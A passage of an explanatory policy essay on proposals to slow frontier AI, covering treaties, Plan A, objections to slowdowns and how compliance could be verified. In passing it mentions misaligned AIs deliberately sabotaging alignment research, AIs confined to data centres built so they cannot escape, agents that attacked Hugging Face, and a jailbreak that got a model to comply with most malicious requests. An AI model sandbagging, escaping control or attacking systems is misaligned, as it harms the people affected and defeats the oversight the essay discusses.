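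A threat of this kind is credible against a weak state. Israel and the United States, for example, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It is much less credible between the United States and China, which could both retaliate with nuclear weapons. If one of them cheated, the other would most likely punish it by resuming the race.

The last three articles let the technical body test permitted models, allow the council to amend the treaty, and set the terms for leaving. A country that leaves has to give 12 months' notice, and then destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving in order to use that hardware would have little reason to give it up. The authors concede that such barriers are hard to maintain in practice, and suggest that the parties could add switches for disabling each other's chips.

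### Why a compute ceiling isn't enough

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that a limit on training compute wouldn't pause AI development, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of *C* FLOP *t* years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes *C* × 3^*t* FLOP today.

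A permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore match a run of 10^27, about the size of today's largest, in a little over six years. Runs at the bottom of the range would become dangerous too. After about four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a run of 10^24 now, and anyone could do it without permission in about a week on 16 unregistered H100s. Lowering the limits every year would help for a while, but governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

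Progress might be slower than this under a treaty, since some past improvements mainly helped very large training runs. It could also be faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years of ordinary progress in one step.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, cited as a precedent for the draft's numerical limits, had a similar weakness. It capped the number and size of battleships, and the leading navies then competed in cruisers, whose numbers it didn't limit. The research ban is meant to close the equivalent gap in AI. It is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, but without it the rest would gradually stop working.

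### Starting with transparency

Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign the full treaty soon. They sketch one possible route to it, in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and share limited information about chips and research.
2. They set up secure communication channels, send each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of very large training runs.
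3. They negotiate the treaty's limits and test ways to verify them, while other countries make safety commitments.
4. They put the full agreement into force.
5. The world uses the extra time to solve alignment and to prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. Countries develop superintelligence safely.

The US–China dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 would fit into the first two stages. Each stage is useful even if the next one never happens, and the early stages require little of either side.

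A binding treaty might take too long to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years, on and off, negotiating the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The authors want to stop before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up research substantially. A year later, Amodei was saying that progress had sped up mainly because models were helping to build their successors. A treaty signed now would probably need some of the more invasive controls that the authors hoped to avoid.

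### Plan A and the call for a prohibition

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, shows what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. The plan would let AI become much more capable before pausing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants the path to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal around 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Each country regulates its own companies and checks the other's compliance, without a global regulator. Companies then train better models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. Development pauses around 2035, once AI matches the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AIs spend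 the next five years working on alignment, inside data centres designed to be impossible to escape from. In 2040, the countries let AI development continue to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The scenario includes a restart because its authors doubt that a pause can last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, gives three main reasons: governments may abandon the deal, secret projects may catch up, and better chips and algorithms may make dangerous models cheap enough to train anywhere. The restart is set for 2040, but Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment by then.

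The two plans differ most over whether AI should do the alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers probably couldn't finish it in a decade alone, but might with the help of a billion fast, expert-level AIs. Scher and colleagues call this kind of plan an irresponsible gamble. Early AIs might be unable to solve the problem, or might be misaligned and deliberately do the work badly. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. The draft treaty would avoid that gamble only if it lasted as long as human researchers needed, which might be decades.

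The draft treaty would keep better training methods from spreading, while Plan A would make companies publish nearly everything about how they train models. Publication would let outsiders check a company's safety work and give companies less reason to race for discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves. But it would also help anyone running a secret project. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says it is still substantially uncertain about such projects.

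Another danger is that the world would have far more chips by the time a deal collapsed. Kokotajlo thinks a renewed race might then start with ten or a hundred times as much compute. He would want countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal, to return everyone to roughly where they started. They would have to destroy some of the world's most valuable property during an international crisis.

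The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, is much shorter than either plan. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon among the other signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported five Nobel laureates and more than 50,000 signatures, and the number of signatures later passed 71,000.

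| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops?** | Large training runs, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Progress beyond the level of top human experts | Development of superintelligence |
| **When?** | When the treaty takes effect | Around 2035 | Immediately |
| **What lets work resume?** | The United States and China both agree | Enough progress on alignment, around 2040 in the scenario | Scientific consensus and public support |

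The statement attracted such a wide range of people partly because it leaves so much open. It doesn't say how close to superintelligence a company may go, who would enforce the ban, or how anyone would measure consensus. A supporter of either plan could sign it. But it is the only one of the three that makes public support a condition for lifting the ban. Under the draft treaty, two governments could lift the ban even if most people objected.

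### How an agreement could end

A treaty that can never end will put off countries that expect great benefits from AI, but one that ends too easily won't protect anyone. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none defined a success that would end the treaty. Their exit rules mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

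Finke wants the condition for relaxing an AI treaty to reflect the real level of risk, leave countries some control over their own affairs, be easy to verify, and have worked before, in that order of importance. No condition meets all four criteria well. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on the level of risk, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the risk better, but governments might not accept its verdict. Several years without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the treaty could deliberately cause an accident.

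Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the system was opened to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. A treaty set to end once a system passed the private test would have ended too soon.

Finke recommends starting the limits immediately and working out the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose them. If the countries still couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period is four months because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time, so if a country outside the treaty began building one, members could leave soon enough to stay ahead.

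Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed treaty only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. But the treaty's text does not make these conditions legal requirements. The treaty has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen it.

The two proposals therefore have opposite defaults. Under the draft treaty, either of the main powers could keep the limits in place by refusing to change them. Under Finke's proposal, a country could apparently end the limits by refusing every condition and then refusing an extension. The draft's default is safer if superintelligence is as dangerous as its authors believe, but governments less sure of the danger would be much more likely to sign Finke's version.

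### Nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties

Nuclear arms control has worked best for large objects that both sides could count. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years. AI chips share some of these advantages. The largest data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

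However, each superpower also had thousands of other warheads, so a few hidden missiles wouldn't have won a war. A hidden AI project might give its owner a permanent lead. AI models are also much easier to copy than missiles. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the most successful arms control agreements, didn't stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from testing nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues say that a superintelligence treaty must not fail even once.

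The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The convention shows that governments will let foreign inspectors into private factories, as an AI treaty would require. American chemical companies lobbied for the convention, partly because countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. But the major powers had little use for the weapons they gave up, since they had better ones, whereas AI may be the most valuable technology they have. The convention also didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

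The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could sell substitutes instead. Members restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. An AI agreement could copy nearly all of this, and the draft treaty already includes trade restrictions and adjustable limits.

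Substitutes are harder to find for AI than for ozone-depleting chemicals. Existing models and specialised systems for medicine or science would provide some of the benefits, but probably not enough to satisfy a government that expects superintelligence to transform its economy. Cheating would also be harder to notice, because air samples can reveal a banned chemical but not a secret discovery about how to train AI. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was still producing one such chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

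AI therefore shares the conditions that make its hardware easy to control, but not those that made cheating unattractive or relatively harmless. How long past treaties lasted is somewhat more encouraging. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew, which would be more than enough time for Plan A, though perhaps not for the draft treaty.

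### Whether states would agree

The most common objection is that such a treaty will never happen. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will didn't exist in 2025, but argue that it would if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. Until then, countries can take the easier early steps, and a finished draft will be ready if a crisis changes leaders' minds.

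States have sometimes agreed to binding treaties soon after an alarming event. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists announced the discovery of the ozone hole. But an AI crisis serious enough to change leaders' minds might leave them very little time to negotiate.

Understanding the danger may not be enough, either. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, yet Amodei still opposes a general pause. People who accept the risk can still doubt that rivals will stop, or believe that careful development is safer than a treaty that might fail. Good inspections could address the doubt about rivals, but not the belief in careful development.

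China may have more reason to agree than many Americans assume. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That advantage for China also makes the deal harder to sell in the United States, where a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, but two years later it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

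Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow Chinese companies too, because they rely heavily on American progress. Congress could start with an ordinary law, but the United States would give up some of its lead before China had promised anything in return.

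## The case against any slowdown agreement

Many people oppose any attempt to slow AI down. Some believe a delay would result in more deaths or let China take the lead. Others distrust the companies or governments that would run the slowdown. Each objection is much stronger against some kinds of agreement than against others.

### Delay costs lives and growth

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most serious estimate of the harm from delay. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI was dangerous, now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. According to *Bostrom on AI development*, Mindplex's summary of the paper, about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. The summary also gives an average lifespan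 of about 1,400 years if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life.

Suppose the average person alive today has 40 years left, and superintelligence would either kill everyone, with probability *p*, or give each person 1,400 years. Building it would then give each person (1 − *p*) × 1,400 expected years, compared with 40 if it is never built. Life expectancy is therefore higher with superintelligence as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

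Few people would take that gamble, partly because 1,400 years may not be 35 times as good as 40. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, for example, the threshold would fall to about 83%. Bostrom tries several such refinements, including models in which safety improves over time or people care less about distant benefits, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

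But the 97% threshold compares building superintelligence with never building it, and most slowdown proposals would only postpone it. The same approach gives a rough limit on how long to wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.78% of a population of 8 billion. Suppose superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, and waiting would remove all the danger. The longest wait that would save more of the people now alive than it cost is then:

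- about 15 months, if the chance of extinction today is 1%
- about 13 years, if it is 10%
- about 32 years, if it is 25%

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk would justify the draft treaty, but they accept that it might last for decades. Counting only people alive today, a pause that long would lead to more deaths than it prevented. A one-year slowdown is much easier to justify on this count, because it would only have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

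The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and including them reverses the result. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay of some decades would postpone them slightly. Bostrom made this point himself in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he deliberately takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only existing people. A reply in the paper's online discussion defends this view as one component of a fuller moral theory, and grants that concern for one's children favours a longer wait.

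A rule that treats a risk to everyone as a simple sum of years is also flawed. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people immediately so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would agree to.

Delay would also mean losing economic growth. If AI raised annual growth by one percentage point in a world economy of more than $100 trillion, a year's delay would leave output over $1 trillion lower in every later year. However, extra money matters less to people as they get richer, and they can only enjoy it if they survive. Growth alone therefore justifies accepting much less risk than longer lives would.

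In many of Bostrom's models, the best strategy is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This counts against stopping now, as the 2023 open letter asked, and against a prohibition with no end date, but much less against a waiting period or a short pause at a dangerous threshold. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, which is a reason to prepare any pause in advance.

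### Restraint helps authoritarian states

In May 2026, four months before Amodei called for a slower pace, his company Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a detailed case for staying ahead of China. It argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that powerful AI could do that work instead, making repression possible on a far greater scale. Security agencies in Xinjiang, in western China, already use facial recognition and biometric data to monitor people in ways that human officers couldn't manage alone.

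The lead also matters militarily. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners received in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic expects new AI capabilities to reach the battlefield within weeks.

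A close race could make AI less safe in every country, because companies would feel more pressure to release models early and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also considers Chinese companies less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. When US government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

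Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on *distillation attacks*, in which Chinese companies use fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go best with that lead in place.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still supports pacing, which is consistent with that concern if democratic countries use up only part of their lead. A country 18 months ahead could spend six months on safety and still be a year ahead. Someone who fears the Chinese government can therefore support both export controls and a modest slowdown. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

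The argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which Kokotajlo thinks is far from certain. Anthropic's evidence on distillation also supports his view that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less to copy. Chinese companies would still narrow the gap, but would probably find it much harder to overtake American ones.

How much China would gain also depends on whether either side can win for good. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no final winner. In that case, the United States could recover from losing some of its lead. But Anthropic also thinks a lead in compute compounds, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and discover better methods. Letting China catch up in compute would therefore be much more dangerous than letting it catch up by one model.

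This objection is strongest against a long slowdown that binds only democratic countries. It is weak against Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, and it would not apply to a treaty that slowed China equally, if neither side could cheat.

### Rules could protect the leading companies

Trump's adviser David Sacks does not object to companies slowing down on their own. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to what they wanted from the government in return, and said they should stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability.

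Sacks responded to Amodei's November essay by alleging *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He says the same rules would not work at all for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

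The argument that fixed compliance costs favor large developers is economically sound. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40%, and might have to close or sell itself to a larger rival. The public would then have fewer developers to choose from, and the remaining companies could raise their prices.

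Legislators can avoid most of this by exempting small developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* directs its requirements at frontier developers, and SB 27 has a spending threshold that exempts start-ups. A business that adapts a small model for its own use would be exempt too. But these exemptions could also cover some risky models. As VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

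Product liability is a weaker substitute than Sacks suggests. From December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. That should encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue. Product liability also does little about models that a company uses only internally. The European Union doesn't rely on liability alone, since its AI Act places direct duties on developers of the most capable models.

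Sacks's charge applies most strongly to a pact among the leading companies, especially one with an antitrust exemption, but also to a licensing system with heavy paperwork. It applies much less to a compute cap or waiting period that covers every large developer equally, because the burden would fall mostly on the companies closest to the frontier. Even an equal rule could help whichever company was ahead when it began. A complete pause, for example, would let the company with the best model keep selling it while its rivals could not train a better one.

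Karpf also distrusts the companies, but he wants more government, while Sacks wants less. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks companies shouldn't set the pace at all. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they ever get in its way. He would rather have the Federal Trade Commission enforce the rules much more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

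Companies need some part in writing the rules because they know the most about how their models work and fail. A government can use that knowledge without letting companies decide how fast to develop AI, as it would under the AI Futures Project's four rules. Karpf's argument therefore counts against company pacts and self-regulation, and for a law. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) similarly calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

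### Governments could abuse the power to enforce a pause

To enforce a long pause, a government would need to know who owns large numbers of chips, what the owners run on them and what leading researchers are working on. It would also need the power to stop that work. It could use these powers to keep the best models for itself, grant exceptions to friendly companies or investigate researchers who criticised it.

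The United States has misused such powers before. After the Second World War, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission control over nuclear materials and secrets. In 1954, the commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He had opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, and his accusers used this against him. The government didn't annul the decision until 2022, long after his death.

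AI could increase the danger. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that the people who work for the executive branch are an important check on it. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, so a president who gives an illegal order can't count on all of them to obey. AI systems that replaced them might obey every time. Anthropic has the same fear about China, but here it applies to a democracy. A pause that let only the government build or use the strongest models could weaken this check and remove outside competition.

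LawAI proposes that Congress should have to consent to major government uses of AI, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. A slowdown law could also bind government projects and give companies a quick way to appeal to the courts. Fixed limits would leave officials less room for favouritism than risk estimates would. The power to withdraw a model already in use needs similar safeguards.

Power could also become concentrated without an agreement. If one company got far ahead through automated AI research, a few executives could gain power that no voter had given them, or a president could seize the company's models in an emergency. The objection is a good reason to limit enforcers' powers, and it is strongest against plans that need extensive surveillance. The draft treaty would restrict what researchers may publish and teach, and Plan A would put nearly all AI chips under the joint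 supervision of two governments. Voluntary pledges and embedded evaluators give governments hardly any new power.

### The Trump administration's position

Trump's early response to calls for a slowdown was mainly about China. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He acknowledged that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help address the risks.

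The next day, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax and said the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). That remark gives people who worry about concentrated power good reason to want limits on any president. Trump also asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, while Sacks was arguing almost the opposite, that regulation would protect the big companies from competition. Each could be right about a different rule, but the administration hadn't settled on one objection. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic".

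On September 24, before his summit with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit nevertheless led to a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, and on September 29 the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that by late October, Washington was losing patience with AI executives and had begun to see them as a political liability.

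Trump's tone softened after the midterm elections on November 3. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), published on November 9, quotes him saying "I don't mind guardrails" and describes him as open to working with Democrats on safeguards. His condition was that the rules not leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China, where he said AI companies faced no such limits.

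Ten days later, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation". The first would rule out a strong American law, while the second mainly rejects international control. Both reports also quote him as opposing anything "to control and stifle" AI, so supporters of a slowdown can take little encouragement from either version.

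Between September and November, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to saying that it needed management. He still did not support a binding limit on the pace of AI, and VandeHei and Allen found on December 2 that there were still no new laws. His condition about China leaves some room for an agreement that slows both countries equally, but very little for a law that slows American companies first, as Kokotajlo now recommends.

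## Whether compliance can be checked

An agreement that slows the United States and China equally is worth little to either country unless each can tell whether the other is keeping it. Companies have the same problem. In the two-company game, the fine needed to keep both sides honest depended on the chance of catching a breach. *Verification* covers all the ways one party can check on another. Its difficulty depends mostly on what the parties have promised.

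### What inspectors would need to see

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest promise to check. Inspectors need to know where the chips are and how much computing they could have done since the last visit. Chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, so inspectors can learn a lot without reading anyone's code.

A cap on research compute also requires inspectors to separate research from a company's other work, which they can do by sampling. If they examined 1,000 randomly chosen chip-hours and found that 50 went to research, the true share would very probably lie between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a company that keeps to a 5% cap from one that uses 10%, provided the inspectors can see what each job was for.

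A waiting period is harder to check. Inspectors can date a model by recording a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. But they also have to establish that nobody used the model for AI research before the wait ended, even though it may be serving customers on the same chips. They can't distinguish research requests from ordinary ones by measuring power use, so somebody has to read the requests or trust a program to read them.

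A ban on certain research is harder still to check, because the forbidden work may need very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier will eventually need more chips, and inspectors will have a better chance of finding these larger clusters.

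### Reports, whistleblowers and interviews

Published reports are the least intrusive check, and companies can start issuing them immediately. SB 27 would start with monthly reports and would not require independent verification of them until October 2028. A company can leave anything it wants to hide out of its own reports.

Many current reports are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is true of companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. A reported research share of 5% is better because an auditor could show that it was false. Scher suggests that several employees from different divisions should also sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts, and can go to prison for lying. Requiring signatures would cost almost nothing,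 but it wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat.

Whistleblowers can reveal what the reports omit, including secret projects. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find these, and neither needs new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the money their tips help it collect, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, and extend the draft treaty's offer of asylum to informants' families.

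Large projects are harder to keep secret. If each person on a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 5 people and 64% with 50. The chances would be lower in a country that punishes informants harshly. They would also fall as AI took over more of the research, because fewer people would know about the project.

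Inspectors can question people who haven't come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview staff at the sites they visit, and the draft treaty would let them interview AI researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, a manageable number for two large governments. An interview could expose anything the researcher knows, so an official from the researcher's own country might have to sit in. Interviewers also need other evidence to check the answers against. US intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these work for screening.

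### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can watch the work done before a model's release, which is most of what a slowdown would limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is sound.

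Outsiders used to have much less access. METR had unusually generous access when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, including internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. As recently as January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often had limited access, information and time.

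Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun receiving the employee-like access that Amodei promised in September. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information.

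The first results came on November 5. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold.

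Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the estimate was to a twofold speedup. If a law imposed limits once AI doubled the speed of research, that detail could determine whether the limits applied. The evaluators found something useful and were willing to disagree with the company in public.

However, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, and they published a table showing which important evidence they could and could not discuss.

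METR had published another review two weeks earlier, under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that the company redacted nothing. But the reviewers had seen only an internal version of the risk report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more confidential information, so a company may cut more from their reviews even when it has less power over what they publish.

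Anthropic said that it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It has a commercial reason to do this, but the reason is also a good one in a slowdown, since a full account of how Anthropic sped up its research might help its rivals do the same. But Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, makes a strong case for publishing more. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry need evidence to help set standards, and they can't tell a good evaluator from one that is friendly to the company if they see only a verdict.

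One compromise would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government agency that had to keep it secret. That body could then check METR's judgement without giving rivals useful information, but it would also be another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later tried to reach its internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

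### The comparison with banks

Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors because supervisors have the force of law behind them and evaluators don't. Gyges (2026) agrees in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and adds that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, and some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at the companies.

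Having many inspectors with legal authority helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they will catch problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office while about 100 government examiners worked inside the bank. The public first learned of the trades from journalists. Six evaluators at Anthropic can investigate particular claims but can't watch everything the company does.

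The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may be a better model. It has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. The inspectors work for the government, so the plants don't choose them. Congress or a state could give AI evaluators the same status, as California's AB 1 would begin to do.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal from employees, who need to know that they can talk safely. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

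Balesni had been working across companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects this. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

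OpenAI has a real interest in confidentiality, because METR also works inside Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, and careless disclosures to METR could help Anthropic. But OpenAI did not say at the time which information it accused the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders couldn't judge the accusation. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation.

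The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever side is right, because employees who don't know which conversations with METR are allowed will probably say less in all of them. The researchers also feared that the way people inside and outside the company had heard about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Companies could reduce this problem by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish them for sharing it. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

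### Compute records

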